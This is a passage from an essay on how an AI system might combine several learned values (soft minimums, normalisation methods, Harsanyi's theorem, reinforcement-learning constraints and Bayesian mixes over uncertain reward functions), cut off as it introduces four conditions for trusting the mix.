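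This result constrains soft minimums and diminishing returns, which are meant to change the exchange rate between values as one of them runs low. No continuous rule can do that while ignoring where each value's zero lies. A designer who wants more protection than a weighted sum offers has to decide what counts as having none of a value, or at least which level of health corresponds to which level of friendship.

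The second row comes from Weymark and Tsui (1997), *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*. They prove that if the scores are positive and every unit is arbitrary, the aggregate must be a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each score to a fixed power and multiplies the results. This ranks outcomes exactly as a weighted sum of logs does. Some of the powers may be zero, which means a value can be ignored. Requiring that an improvement in any single value always counts rules this out, but then no continuous rule works if scores can be exactly zero. For example, if one score is zero, the product stays at zero however much the other values improve.

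If scores can be negative, the only possible rule is a "dictatorship", in which one value alone determines every comparison. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of this theorem, which Weymark and Tsui proved first. Changing the two units can turn any outcome where health is positive and friendship is negative into any other such outcome, so they must all compare with (0, 0) in the same way. For example, if (1,000, −0.001) is better than (0, 0), then (0.001, −1,000) must be too, even though its health score is barely positive and its friendship score is very negative.

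Nebel shows that the verdict can't be "worse than (0, 0)" both for these outcomes and for those with negative health and positive friendship. If it were, weak Pareto would make (0, −1) worse than (0, 0). By continuity, (0, −1) would also be worse than some outcome (−δ, 0) very close to (0, 0), which would in turn be worse than some even closer outcome (0, −ε). But changing friendship's unit turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) unchanged, so (0, −ε) would have to be both better and worse than (−δ, 0). The rest of the proof rules out the other alternatives, leaving only the case where a single value decides everything.

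Being able to compare some of the values with each other doesn't necessarily help. An AI might learn one family of values from medical data and another from surveys about relationships, with scores comparable within each family but not between them. *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales* studies groups of people whose scales are independent in this way, and finds that one group's scores always determine the entire ranking.

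The theorems don't prove that combining values is hopeless, because they describe what happens when a designer has no information about how the scales relate. The natural response is to gather that information. Nebel also points out that several writers, including himself, question whether a ranking must ignore units just because they are arbitrary. A doctor can record a patient's body weight in pounds or kilograms without changing the dose, as long as the dosing formula changes too. Similarly, a designer who rescales health can adjust the weight given to it to match, although someone must have known the right weight to begin with.

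### The zero point that comparisons cannot reveal

Learned values have this problem in a severe form because of how AI systems usually learn them. People look at pairs of outcomes, or pairs of answers from a language model, and say which is better. The system then typically fits the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each outcome a score r and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r(A) − r(B)) ) )

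This formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves each prediction unchanged. No amount of comparison data can therefore determine the zero point, which depends instead on details of the training procedure. For language models, the zero point may even differ from one question to the next, because people usually compare answers to the same question.

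Suppose a developer trains one model on helpfulness and another on honesty. Answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, while answer B scores 2 on both. B wins under a hard minimum because its lowest score is 2 and A's is 1. If training had produced honesty scores 5 points higher, A would have (4, 6), B would have (2, 7), and A would win. Both versions of the honesty model fit the human data equally well. Adding the scores would favor A in both cases.

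The Bradley–Terry model gives scores a less arbitrary unit, but that unit may not measure what the designer wants. A one-point difference means that people choose the higher-scoring option about 73% of the time. A 99% majority corresponds to 4.6 points and a 60% majority to 0.4. The gap in tidiness between two rooms will therefore be large if nearly everyone can see which is tidier, while the gap in meaning between two lives will be small if people find it hard to say which has more. The scores measure how predictable people's answers are, and people can agree almost unanimously about things that hardly matter to them.

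### Giving every value the same range or spread

The simplest way to fix the scales is *range normalisation*, also known as min-max or zero-one normalisation, which sets each value's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. In the 12-unit example, health can run from 0 to 36, friendship from 0 to 24 and learning from 0 to 12. After range normalisation, a unit of effort adds one-twelfth to whichever value receives it. The logs, the soft minimum at any sharpness and the hard minimum now all lead to four units each, for an outcome of (12, 8, 4). The equal-weight sum is the same for every division of the 12 units. Multiplying health by 100 or adding 5 to learning no longer affects the result.

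Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, recommends normalisation for this reason. He considers an AI that is uncertain which of many reward functions is right and maximises a weighted sum of them. Without normalisation, the AI puts its resources into whichever functions are easy to satisfy and not too improbable. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, since a long list of candidates will always contain some that are unusually easy. He writes that the standard normalisation methods each introduce small distortions but remove this problem entirely. That claim seems right, though the tie above shows that normalising doesn't make a weighted sum favour balance.

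The distortions can be large, however, if the designer sets each value's range using only the options available at the moment, because trivial differences can then count as much as important ones. Suppose one plan gives a person an extra minute of sleep but ends a friendship, and the alternative does neither. After rescaling, each value differs by 1 between the two plans, so the minute counts as much as the friendship. In the 12-unit example, when learning becomes ten times harder, its range shrinks tenfold, and the AI still spends four units of effort to gain 0.4 points.

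Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call this the narrow approach and reject it. They show that it can produce cycles, recommending A over B, B over C and C over A as the available options change. They prefer to normalise once across all the decisions someone might face, weighted by how likely each was before any evidence. They admit this is much harder to use, because you must know roughly where an option falls among all possible options.

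They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and suggest more speculatively that the method could help with incommensurable goods, such as human welfare and the environment. They want theories with equal probability to have "equal say", and they argue that range normalisation fails this test. In their example, Sophie gives 1% probability to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism. Under her utilitarianism, the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, which would imply that Sophie should tell the truth, even if she gave the absolutist theory a probability of 0.000001%.

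The absolutist theory dominates because it puts nearly all options at one of two extremes. A learned value's scores could be distributed the same way. A model trained to recognise "respects the person's privacy" might score almost everything 0 or 1, and would then dominate a model of comfort whose scores cluster around the middle.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour *variance normalisation*, which rescales each function until its scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Their first argument is geometrical. A function that gives every option the same score has no influence on any choice, so they measure a function's "say" by its distance from the nearest such function. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Other definitions of distance lead to other methods,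 including range normalisation. Their second argument comes from voting theory. They ask how much a tiny increase in a theory's probability would improve decisions by that theory's own standards, and prove that only variance normalisation makes this gain equal for every theory. These two independent arguments give variance normalisation an advantage over the other methods, though both depend on how one defines "say".

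Variance normalisation stops values with only two levels from dominating, but it gives rare, extreme scores more weight than range normalisation does. This is worrying for an AI that searches hard for the best outcome, because it has the least data about those scores. Imagine 100 equally likely outcomes. Privacy is 0 in half of them and 1 in the other half, a standard deviation of 0.5. Comfort is 0.5 in 98 of them, 0 in one and 1 in one, a standard deviation of about 0.07. Dividing each value by its standard deviation makes the whole range of privacy worth 2 points and the move from ordinary comfort to the single best case worth about 7, so the AI will give up privacy to get that case. Under range normalisation, the same move would be worth half as much as privacy.

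Armstrong worked on these questions with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but he ranks the methods differently. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he compares five of them and finds that range normalisation has the best formal properties, even though he calls it the dumbest. Listing the same option more than once doesn't affect range normalisation, but it does affect variance normalisation. For example, if a value scores 0 for one option and 1 for another, the standard deviation is 0.5, but listing the better option nine times reduces it to 0.3, which increases the value's influence by two-thirds. Irrelevant details, such as the colour of ink in a proposal, can have a similar effect by splitting one situation into several.

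Armstrong still finds range normalisation conceptually odd, because it isn't clear why the worst possible outcome should matter so much. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the range as the most that a maximiser of the function would pay to take control of decisions from an agent trying to minimise it. An AI choosing a holiday or a treatment plan isn't usually competing with such an agent. If a designer thinks of an outcome ten times further down the scale than the previous worst one, normalisation shrinks every ordinary difference in that value to roughly a tenth of its former size.

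Variance normalisation sets the unit of each scale but not its zero point, and soft minimums and diminishing returns depend on both. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord normalise functions in order to add them, and they rightly say that the averages don't need to be fixed, since zero points don't affect how a sum ranks the options. They mention that one could subtract the average from every score, which gives *z-scores*. But many z-scores are negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. A soft minimum would work if average health and average friendship were equally good levels to be at, but that assumption is false for someone whose likely futures are all lonely.

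### Measuring from a reference outcome

Another remedy is to choose a reference outcome and measure every value as a gain over it. In 1950 John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that multiplies together the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Kaneko and Nakamura's Nash social welfare function, from 1979, does the same with a reference state that is as bad as possible for everyone. Changing a value's unit or zero point doesn't affect how the product of the gains, or equivalently the sum of their logs, ranks the outcomes. This method escapes the dictatorship theorem by using extra information, the reference outcome.

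The result depends heavily on the choice of reference outcome. A catastrophic reference can remove the protection that logarithms were supposed to give, even though it ensures that no real outcome will fall below it. In the 12-unit example, suppose the reference lies D points below the starting level on every value. Once D passes about 10.3, the AI stops putting any effort into learning. When D reaches 72, it puts all its effort into health, as it would under the plain sum. A logarithm is nearly straight far from zero, so an AI that compares everyday choices with torture or extinction will apply hardly any diminishing returns to them.

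Using the person's present situation as the reference has the opposite problem. Suppose someone already has 5 points of learning and no health or friendship. Measured from the present, all three values start at zero, so the AI gives four units to each and learning ends at 9, even though it needed the least help. Logarithms are also undefined for a plan that leaves any value even slightly below its present level, however much good the plan does elsewhere.

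Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, designed functions that can cope with losses. They argue that an AI should compare each action with doing nothing, which scores 0, and that any transformation should keep gains positive and losses negative. Their preferred function is ln(1 + x) for gains and 1 − exp(−x) for losses. Falling from 3 to 0 costs 1.4 points, while falling from 0 to −3 costs 19.1. The AI's caution therefore depends heavily on where "doing nothing" lies. (The log-sigmoid transform, which researchers have applied to language-model rewards, also needs a reference score.)

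The unit also matters. Smith and colleagues built their functions for scores mostly between −3 and 3, but their test environments produced much larger ones, so they suggest a rescaling they call "zero-deviation". It makes the average distance from zero equal to 1 without subtracting the mean, so doing nothing keeps its score of 0. They had not yet tried this, but they did run tests in gridworlds (small grid-based environments) with the rewards multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. Zero-deviation preserves the zero point better than z-scores do, but it would still give a value whose scores are usually tiny as much influence as one with large stakes.

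### Asking people how they would trade one value for another

We can learn how much people care about a value by asking them, but not from statistics about a function's scores. Suppose someone has 12 points of health and 8 of friendship, and says they would give up 1.5 points of health for one more of friendship. (A real interviewer would ask about symptoms and evenings with friends instead of points.) This answer fits a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on health and 1.5 on friendship. It also fits an equal-weight sum of logs, which at these scores trades health for friendship at a rate of 12/8, or 1.5.

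A second question at a different level separates the two. If friendship fell to 2, the weighted sum would still imply a rate of 1.5, while the logs would imply 12/2, or 6. Suppose the person says 3. Neither formula fits, but a sum of logs does if friendship gets a weight of 1.5 and its zero point moves down by 4:

1.5 × 12 / (8 + 4) = 1.5 and 1.5 × 12 / (2 + 4) = 3

The two answers determine friendship's zero point, assuming that health's was already right and that the logarithm is the right shape. Comparisons of friendship alone could not determine it. Developers could therefore learn zero points by asking people to compare outcomes that differ in several values at once, instead of training each value separately and combining them afterwards.

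This seems the most promising remedy because it uses evidence about what we want to know. It also fits Armstrong's stated ideal of copying how people trade off their preferences at different levels of fulfilment. But the evidence will be thin. Fitting a curve requires asking people about many levels of each value, and with dozens of values there are too many combinations to ask about. People can also report what they would give up from roughly where they are now, but few can say how much health they would trade for friendship after ten years alone.

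A simpler version measures every value function against a common unit. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed making one dollar worth the same under each function, so that remote utopias and dystopias would no longer set the scale. Another reply noted that this gives pathological answers for functions in which money barely matters, since its tiny effect has to be scaled up to match the value of a dollar under the other functions. It suggested using a small fraction of everything a person owns instead. That would help with values that resources can improve, but less with something like honesty.

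### Entering the same value twice

Even with good scales, duplicating a value still acts like giving it more weight, as it did in the earlier example with ten copies of health. The table shows the effect of one duplicate, which can occur when an AI learns "being healthy" and "being in good shape" from different data and the two functions turn out identical.

| Rule | Health entered once | Health entered twice |
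|---|---|---|
| Sum of logs | (12, 8, 4) | (18, 6, 3) |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.1 | (13.6, 9.6, 2.7) | (19.3, 8.3, 1.4) |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | (7.3, 6.8, 6.2) | (7.8, 6.7, 6.0) |
| Hard minimum | (6.5, 6.5, 6.5) | (6.5, 6.5, 6.5) |

Adding a second copy of health doubles its weight under the sum of logs and changes nothing under the hard minimum. Under the soft minimum, it has the same effect as lowering health's scores by ln(2)/β, where β is the sharpness. That is 0.69 points when β = 1 and 6.9 when β = 0.1, so the copy makes little difference when the soft minimum is sharp but cuts learning by half when it is gentle.

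Normalising each function separately does nothing about this, and some methods that normalise them jointly make it worse. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong imagines picking one function at random to dictate the policy, then scales each function by the gap between its best result and its expected result under this random dictator. Suppose nine of ten functions agree completely and the tenth is incompatible with them. The expected result for each of the nine is 0.9 of its best, a gap of 0.1, so its scores are multiplied by 10. The tenth has a gap of 0.9 and a multiplier of about 1.1. In the sum, the nine outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 if every function counted equally. Armstrong describes this as a double boost and says that the obvious fixes make the method discontinuous.

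Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but learned values are more likely to be near-copies with different errors, and these affect even the hard minimum. If ten models of health each make independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of the ten will be about 1.5 points too low on average. The AI will then underestimate how well health is served and spend extra effort on it. Averaging the ten models first would reduce the error and count health once, but someone would have to decide which models belong together.

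## Should the values be balanced at every moment, over time, or in expectation?

An AI's actions have effects over time, and the AI rarely knows for certain what those effects will be. It can therefore apply a soft minimum to the values' scores at each moment, to each value's total over a period, or to each value's average across possible futures. This choice can reverse which of two actions ranks higher, even when the formula is the same.

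Suppose an agent acts for ten steps. It can alternate between two activities, producing (1, 0) on one step and (0, 1) on the next, for a total of (5, 5). Or it can divide every step between them, which loses a fifth of its output to switching and produces (0.4, 0.4) each time, for a total of (4, 4).

| Rule | Alternating, scored step by step | Dividing, scored step by step | Alternating, scored on totals | Dividing, scored on totals |
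|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Hard minimum | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | −3.1 | −2.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Sum of square roots | 10 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 4 |

When the agent applies the rule at each step and adds the results, alternating scores higher than dividing under the sum, but dividing scores higher under the other three rules. When the agent applies the rule to the totals, alternating scores higher under all four.

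Armstrong's wish to be both generous and a reader is about how much he gives and reads in total, since he doesn't need to do both at once. Taking the minimum at every moment would make almost any ordinary day count as a failure.

The result also depends on how long a step or period is. Someone who reads all morning and sees friends in the evening scores zero every hour under a hard minimum, but does well if a step lasts a day. Lifetime totals can make thirty years of solitude followed by thirty sociable years look perfectly balanced. Longer periods also make the minimum sharper, because yearly totals are about 365 times as large as daily scores, so a β chosen for single days is in effect about 365 times as large when applied to a year. Using the average per day instead of the total avoids this change in sharpness.

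The choice between scoring moments and scoring totals should depend on how the harm or benefit builds up. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car hitting obstacles. Many light bumps don't add up to one severe crash, so the penalty should apply to each impact separately. A toxic chemical can hurt people through one large dose or many small ones, so an employer has to monitor both individual doses and the total.

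They simulated this with three workers, who absorb 25%, 40% and 80% of the toxicity of a task, and three daily tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a 30-day month. An agent trained on daily harm kept the workers on the tasks that matched their skill. Ignoring random variation, the workers then absorb 17.5, 10 and 8 a day, all below 25, but the first accumulates 525 over the month. An agent trained on the harm from each month's total rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose near 400, though daily doses sometimes exceeded 25.

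Two other objectives led the agent to sacrifice the least experienced worker. One applied the harm curve to average monthly totals, and the other multiplied the scores for all the timescales together. This probably happened largely because the curve flattens at high doses. Once a worker is far past the threshold, further exposure adds little to the measured harm, so the agent scores better by concentrating the harm on one person. A soft minimum would give that person more weight. Mertens and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm for each objective, which may account for some of the differences.

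### A coin flip or a sure thing

Now suppose an AI can flip a fair coin that leads to (10, 0) or (0, 10), or take (4, 4) for certain. The flip gives each value 5 on average, so the *minimum of the expected values* is 5 for the flip and 4 for the certain option. An AI that maximises this quantity flips the coin. Either result of the flip leaves one value at zero, so the *expected minimum* is 0 for the flip and 4 for the certain option. An AI that maximises the expected minimum therefore takes (4, 4). Researchers on multi-objective reinforcement learning call the general versions of these procedures "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns", respectively.

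*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends applying the formula to expected values when someone benefits from many runs of a policy, and to each outcome when they benefit from a single run. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes many videos a day, and cares about average speed and power use, with a patient who will have a treatment once. Because people live once, taking the minimum within each outcome and then averaging across outcomes seems the better default for decisions that shape a whole life.

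Repetition narrows the gap between the two. Suppose the AI faces the same choice many times and must commit to always flipping or always taking (4, 4). If it scores the totals, flipping has the higher expected minimum once there are at least 16 choices, because the heads and tails roughly balance. With 100 choices, the expected minimum is about 460 for flipping and 400 for taking (4, 4).

### What Harsanyi's theorem rules out

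Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that anyone who handles risk consistently and respects everyone's interests must add people's utilities. If we replace his people with learned values, the theorem has three assumptions:

- Each value ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.
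- The aggregate also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another by every value, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better by some value, it is better overall. This is *ex-ante Pareto*.

The conclusion is that the aggregate must be a weighted sum of the values' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Let each value's utility run from 0 to 1, and let W be the utility of the aggregate, with W(0, 0) = 0. Compare an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b). In both gambles, health has an even chance of a or 0, and friendship has an even chance of b or 0. Both values rank the gambles equally, so the aggregate must too:

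W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b)

A utility scale also makes a certain score of a exactly as good as a probability a of getting 1 and otherwise 0. So W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0), and likewise for b. Substituting gives

W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1)

which is a weighted sum. The proof assumes that any level of health can occur with any level of friendship. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof also needed this and that later proofs avoid it.

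Weakening ex-ante Pareto so that it applies only when a gamble is better by every value doesn't help much. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that combines everyone's preferences, explains why. Suppose every value ranks A and B equally and ranks some C above some D. If we mix a tiny chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, the first mixture is better by every value, so the aggregate must rank it higher. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the aggregate must rank A at least as high as B. Swapping C and D shows that it must also rank B at least as high as A, so it must rank them equally.

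A non-linear procedure therefore has to give something up. The table treats each value's expected total as its utility.

| Procedure | Does the aggregate follow expected utility? | Does it respect ex-ante Pareto? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with positive weights | Yes | Yes |
| Soft minimum of expected totals | No | Yes |
| Expected soft minimum of totals | Yes | No |
| Soft minimum at each step, then added | Yes | No |

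The minimum of expected values violates *Independence*, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Independence requires that if one prospect is better than another, mixing both with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. Under a hard minimum, (1, 1) is better than (10, 0). Mixing each with an even chance of (0, 10) gives expected values of (0.5, 5.5) and (5, 5), so the second is now better.

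This can make an AI behave foolishly. Suppose it turns down (4, 4) for the coin flip, and the coin gives it (10, 0). If someone offers to exchange that for (1, 1), the AI accepts, because the lower number rises from 0 to 1. It would do the same after (0, 10), so it ends up with (1, 1) for certain after refusing (4, 4). The AI could avoid this by committing to keep whatever the coin gives it, but it would then have to follow a plan that it no longer considers best.

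The expected minimum avoids this problem but violates ex-ante Pareto, because it rejects the flip even though both values would have a higher average with it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several writers who accept Pareto for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. This position seems easier to defend for one person's values than for a group of people. A person can complain that an AI worsened their prospects, but health and friendship have no interests of their own, and what matters is how they combine in someone's life.

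Harsanyi's theorem is also compatible with diminishing returns. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, if utility is the square root of well-being, five units of well-being for each of two people is better than ten for one and none for the other, and the total is still a sum of utilities. A concave sum of learned values therefore satisfies every assumption of the theorem if its curve matches how each value should treat risk. Scores learned from comparisons of outcomes without risk don't determine this curve, because they don't establish that an even gamble between 0 and 10 is worth 5.

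The log-sum-exp soft minimum and the sum of negative exponentials can also disagree about gambles, though they always rank sure outcomes the same way. Take β = 1 and compare an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0) with a sure (1, 1). The soft minimum averages 4.3 for the gamble and is 0.3 for the sure option, so it ranks the gamble higher. The sum of negative exponentials averages −1.0 for the gamble and is −0.74 for the sure option, so it ranks the sure option higher. Of the two, only the expected sum satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions. A designer who has chosen β and how to rank sure outcomes still has to choose between the two formulas.

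The proof compares two gambles. In the first, an AI gives someone an even chance of having both health and friends or having neither. In the second, it guarantees exactly one of them and lets a coin decide which. Any sum, concave or not, ranks the gambles equally if the scores are the same, but the expected soft minimum is higher for the first. Many people would surely choose the second, to avoid ending up with nothing. To represent them, a designer would need to apply another concave function to the soft minimum, one more sharply curved than the function that turns it back into a sum of exponentials.

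### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, attacked the assumption that society should follow expected utility. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, so giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann, yet the toss seems fairer because it gives Bob a chance. Taking the minimum of the patients' expected values also favors the toss, which scores 0.5, while giving the drug to Ann scores 0.

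Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is then a different outcome from losing because the hospital preferred the other patient, so Independence allows us to prefer the toss. This reply keeps the axiom but weakens it, because almost any choice becomes consistent with Independence if enough of the procedure counts as part of the outcome.

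They can also object that if the coin picks Ann, the hospital is again about to give her the drug for certain, so the argument for tossing a coin seems to apply again, and would after every toss. Diamond's supporters can sensibly answer that Bob has already had his chance, but this makes the earlier toss part of what matters, as in the reply about fairness.

Diamond's objection is strong when an AI chooses between people, but much weaker when it balances values within a single life. A value such as friendship has no claim to a fair chance, and someone left lonely by a coin flip gains little from knowing that it might have left them ill instead.

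### What an ordinary reward can express

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward is *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. The agent learns to maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markovian reward ranks all policies the same way as a multi-objective goal, then so does some weighted sum of the goal's original rewards. A single Markovian reward therefore cannot express the hard minimum of expected totals unless one of the original rewards always has the lowest total. It cannot express soft minimums or other non-linear rules either.

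The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Every expected total is a linear function of those frequencies. If a single reward's ranking of policies depends only on the separate totals, its own expected total must be a linear combination of them. Skalse and Abate compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem, though their result covers infinitely many outcomes and considers only gambles that some policy can produce.

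They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. If a developer only wanted one particular policy to rank highest, an ordinary reward would be enough, as long as that policy always takes the same action in the same state. But the developer would have to know the policy already.

To explain the result, Skalse and Abate imagine an agent that can earn a point of either of two rewards at each step, and say the best choice may depend on what it has earned so far. The goal in their theorem is the minimum of expected totals, but this explanation fits the expected minimum better. An agent with no memory can make the expected totals equal by tossing a coin at every step. An ordinary reward still can't express this goal, because it can never make tossing the coin strictly better than both actions.

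Diminishing returns on totals have the same problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward has a total that equals the logarithm of another reward's total for every possible history. The same is true of the other standard risk-averse functions. There can be an exception when the environment is shaped like a tree, so that each state reveals the full history before it.

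A developer who calculates a soft minimum of the scores at each step and trains an ordinary agent on the result gets balance at each step but not over time. This problem disappears when each value is scored only once. For example, if people grade a language model's complete answer for honesty and helpfulness, the soft minimum of the two grades is an ordinary reward, although it won't balance one answer against the next.

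### Giving the agent a running total

The agent can balance totals if its state includes what each value has received so far. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step problem. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent then chooses one of the two to add. An agent that knows the first result picks the other one and gets a minimum of 4 every time. Without that knowledge, it guesses wrong half the time, so its average minimum is 2.

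*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the problem back into an ordinary one by rewarding each step with the increase it causes in the aggregate of the running totals. For the alternating agent and a hard minimum, the totals go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), so the first two rewards are 0 and 1. This pattern repeats, and the rewards add up to 5 after ten steps. The rewards sum to the final aggregate minus its starting level, so an ordinary algorithm can maximise the expected minimum of the totals.

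This method takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of state and totals. With three values and 100 possible totals for each, every original state becomes a million states. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) proves that even approximately maximising the expected geometric mean of the totals is computationally intractable, including in problems small enough to store in a table. The paper's version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does converge, and in the paper's experiments it outperformed weighted sums and mixtures of them.

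Rewards that depend on a final total can also be hard to learn from. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a driver who wants a pleasant trip within a toll budget. The state tracks the money, and the driver gets a reward only on arrival. The paper notes that this reward specifies the best policy correctly but may be poor for learning and exploration.

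Running totals also have a drawback after training. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent using them still needs rewards once it has stopped learning, unlike an ordinary agent, because it must keep updating the totals. A robot may therefore have to keep carrying sensors that it needed only for calculating rewards. They suggest using a learned model to predict the rewards, but in the two-step problem such a model would predict (2, 2) for the first step, and the agent would again have to act without knowing which reward it had actually received. A safer route that always gave (3, 3) would then be the better choice. They therefore recommend training the agent with the predicted rewards from the start whenever the real ones won't be available later.

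An AI that balances a person's values over time has to measure how well each one is satisfied for as long as the AI runs. Small errors accumulate. If its model overestimates the person's health by 0.1 points a day, the running total is 36.5 points too high after a year, and the AI will neglect their health because it appears to be well served.

Dedicated algorithms can instead maximise a soft minimum of *expected* totals. Most standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits an action's value into its immediate reward and the value of what follows. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that non-linear formulas break this equation, because they don't distribute over the sum. For example, (4, 0) now and (0, 4) later each have a minimum of 0, but together they have a minimum of 4. (Some experimenters simply apply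 the formula to the agent's separate estimates of each future total.)

Skalse and Abate suggest following the slope of the aggregate. Suppose the current policy's expected totals are (12, 8, 4). With β = 0.1, the slopes of the soft minimum with respect to those totals are 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47. The algorithm uses these slopes as weights in an ordinary sum, improves the policy slightly on that sum, then estimates the totals again and recalculates the weights. The improvements have to be small because training fully on any one set of weights could produce a policy that puts all its effort into a single value. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when the aggregate is concave, as the log-sum-exp soft minimum is, certain reinforcement-learning algorithms can solve the problem when combined with online learning, which updates its choices as results arrive.

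Balancing the values in expectation needs no running totals, but it can leave individual lives unbalanced because it only balances averages. An assistant trained this way to serve a million people could score well by giving half of them only good health and the other half only good friends.

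## Is a soft minimum better than averaging over what people might value?

An AI can be unsure what people value as well as what its actions will do. Two candidate value functions might fit the human data equally well, even though one rewards time with friends and the other rewards time alone. A *Bayesian mix* averages the candidates, weighting each by the probability that it is right. The AI could instead maximise a hard or soft minimum over the candidates, so that it does tolerably well by every function that might be right.

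Armstrong defends the mix with the example of a robot on a row of three squares. One reward function gives a point for each turn the robot spends on the left square, the other gives a point for each turn on the right, and neither rewards the middle. The robot assigns the left function a probability of 50.1% and the right one 49.9%, and cannot learn more. If it maximises the mix, it goes left and stays there forever. A gap of 0.2 percentage points makes the other function irrelevant, which looks like a Goodhart effect.

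Armstrong argues that this is the best policy, even for someone who wants only the right-hand reward. Suppose they must choose the robot's rule when each function has an even chance of turning out to be the more probable one. If the robot backs the more probable function, they have an even chance of getting a point every turn, for an average of 0.5 per turn. If it shuttles between the two sides, it spends half its turns in the middle, and they average 0.25. They would choose the first rule, although they might regret it once they learned the probabilities.

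The argument is correct, but shuttling is an unusually wasteful way to be fair. The robot could spend 500 turns on one side, one in the middle and 500 on the other, and it would score 500 points under either function. Staying on one side would give it an even chance of 1,001 points or nothing, an average of 500.5. Anyone even slightly averse to risk would prefer the certain 500.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on Armstrong's post that the example also depends on the robot being unable to learn. If it can gather information about the true reward, he wrote, it is almost always worse to optimise the most likely or expected reward. Over 1,001 turns, going straight to the left earns 501.5 points on average. A robot that waited in the middle to be told the right answer would do better if the answer came within 499 turns. Armstrong agreed. A full Bayesian calculation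 would count the value of waiting, so Shah's point is a reason to include future learning in the calculation, but not a reason to reject the mix itself.

Armstrong then makes the rewards shrink slightly. The nth turn on a side earns 1/(log n + 1), which with natural logarithms is 1 point for the first turn, 0.30 for the tenth and 0.13 for the thousandth. He also discounts later rewards, because otherwise the robot could put off crossing forever. As long as both functions have nonzero probability, the best policy now visits both sides infinitely often, because the reward for another turn on the left keeps falling until it is worth less than crossing to the right.

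"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. If the left function had a probability of 99%, the robot would spend more than 10⁴² turns on the left before it first crossed. At 60%, ignoring the loss from crossing, it would spend about 52,000 turns on the left for its first 1,000 on the right. If the nth turn were worth 1/n instead, which is close to a sum of logs, the split would be 60 to 40. The robot is maximising a concave sum weighted by the probabilities, so how evenly it divides its turns depends on how sharply the returns diminish.

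The AI may also not know how quickly the returns to each value diminish. An anonymous commenter on the post worried that the functions whose returns diminish most slowly would dominate an average. Suppose friendship is equally likely to be worth √x or ln(1 + x). When x is 10,000, the square root is still rising 50 times as fast as the logarithm, so the average behaves almost exactly like the square root. Armstrong replied that the AI should renormalise the functions. This helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem, because even if both functions are scaled to run from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 10,000, the square root still rises 4.6 times as fast at the top of that range.

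### Four conditions for trusting the mix

Armstrong concludes that we shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

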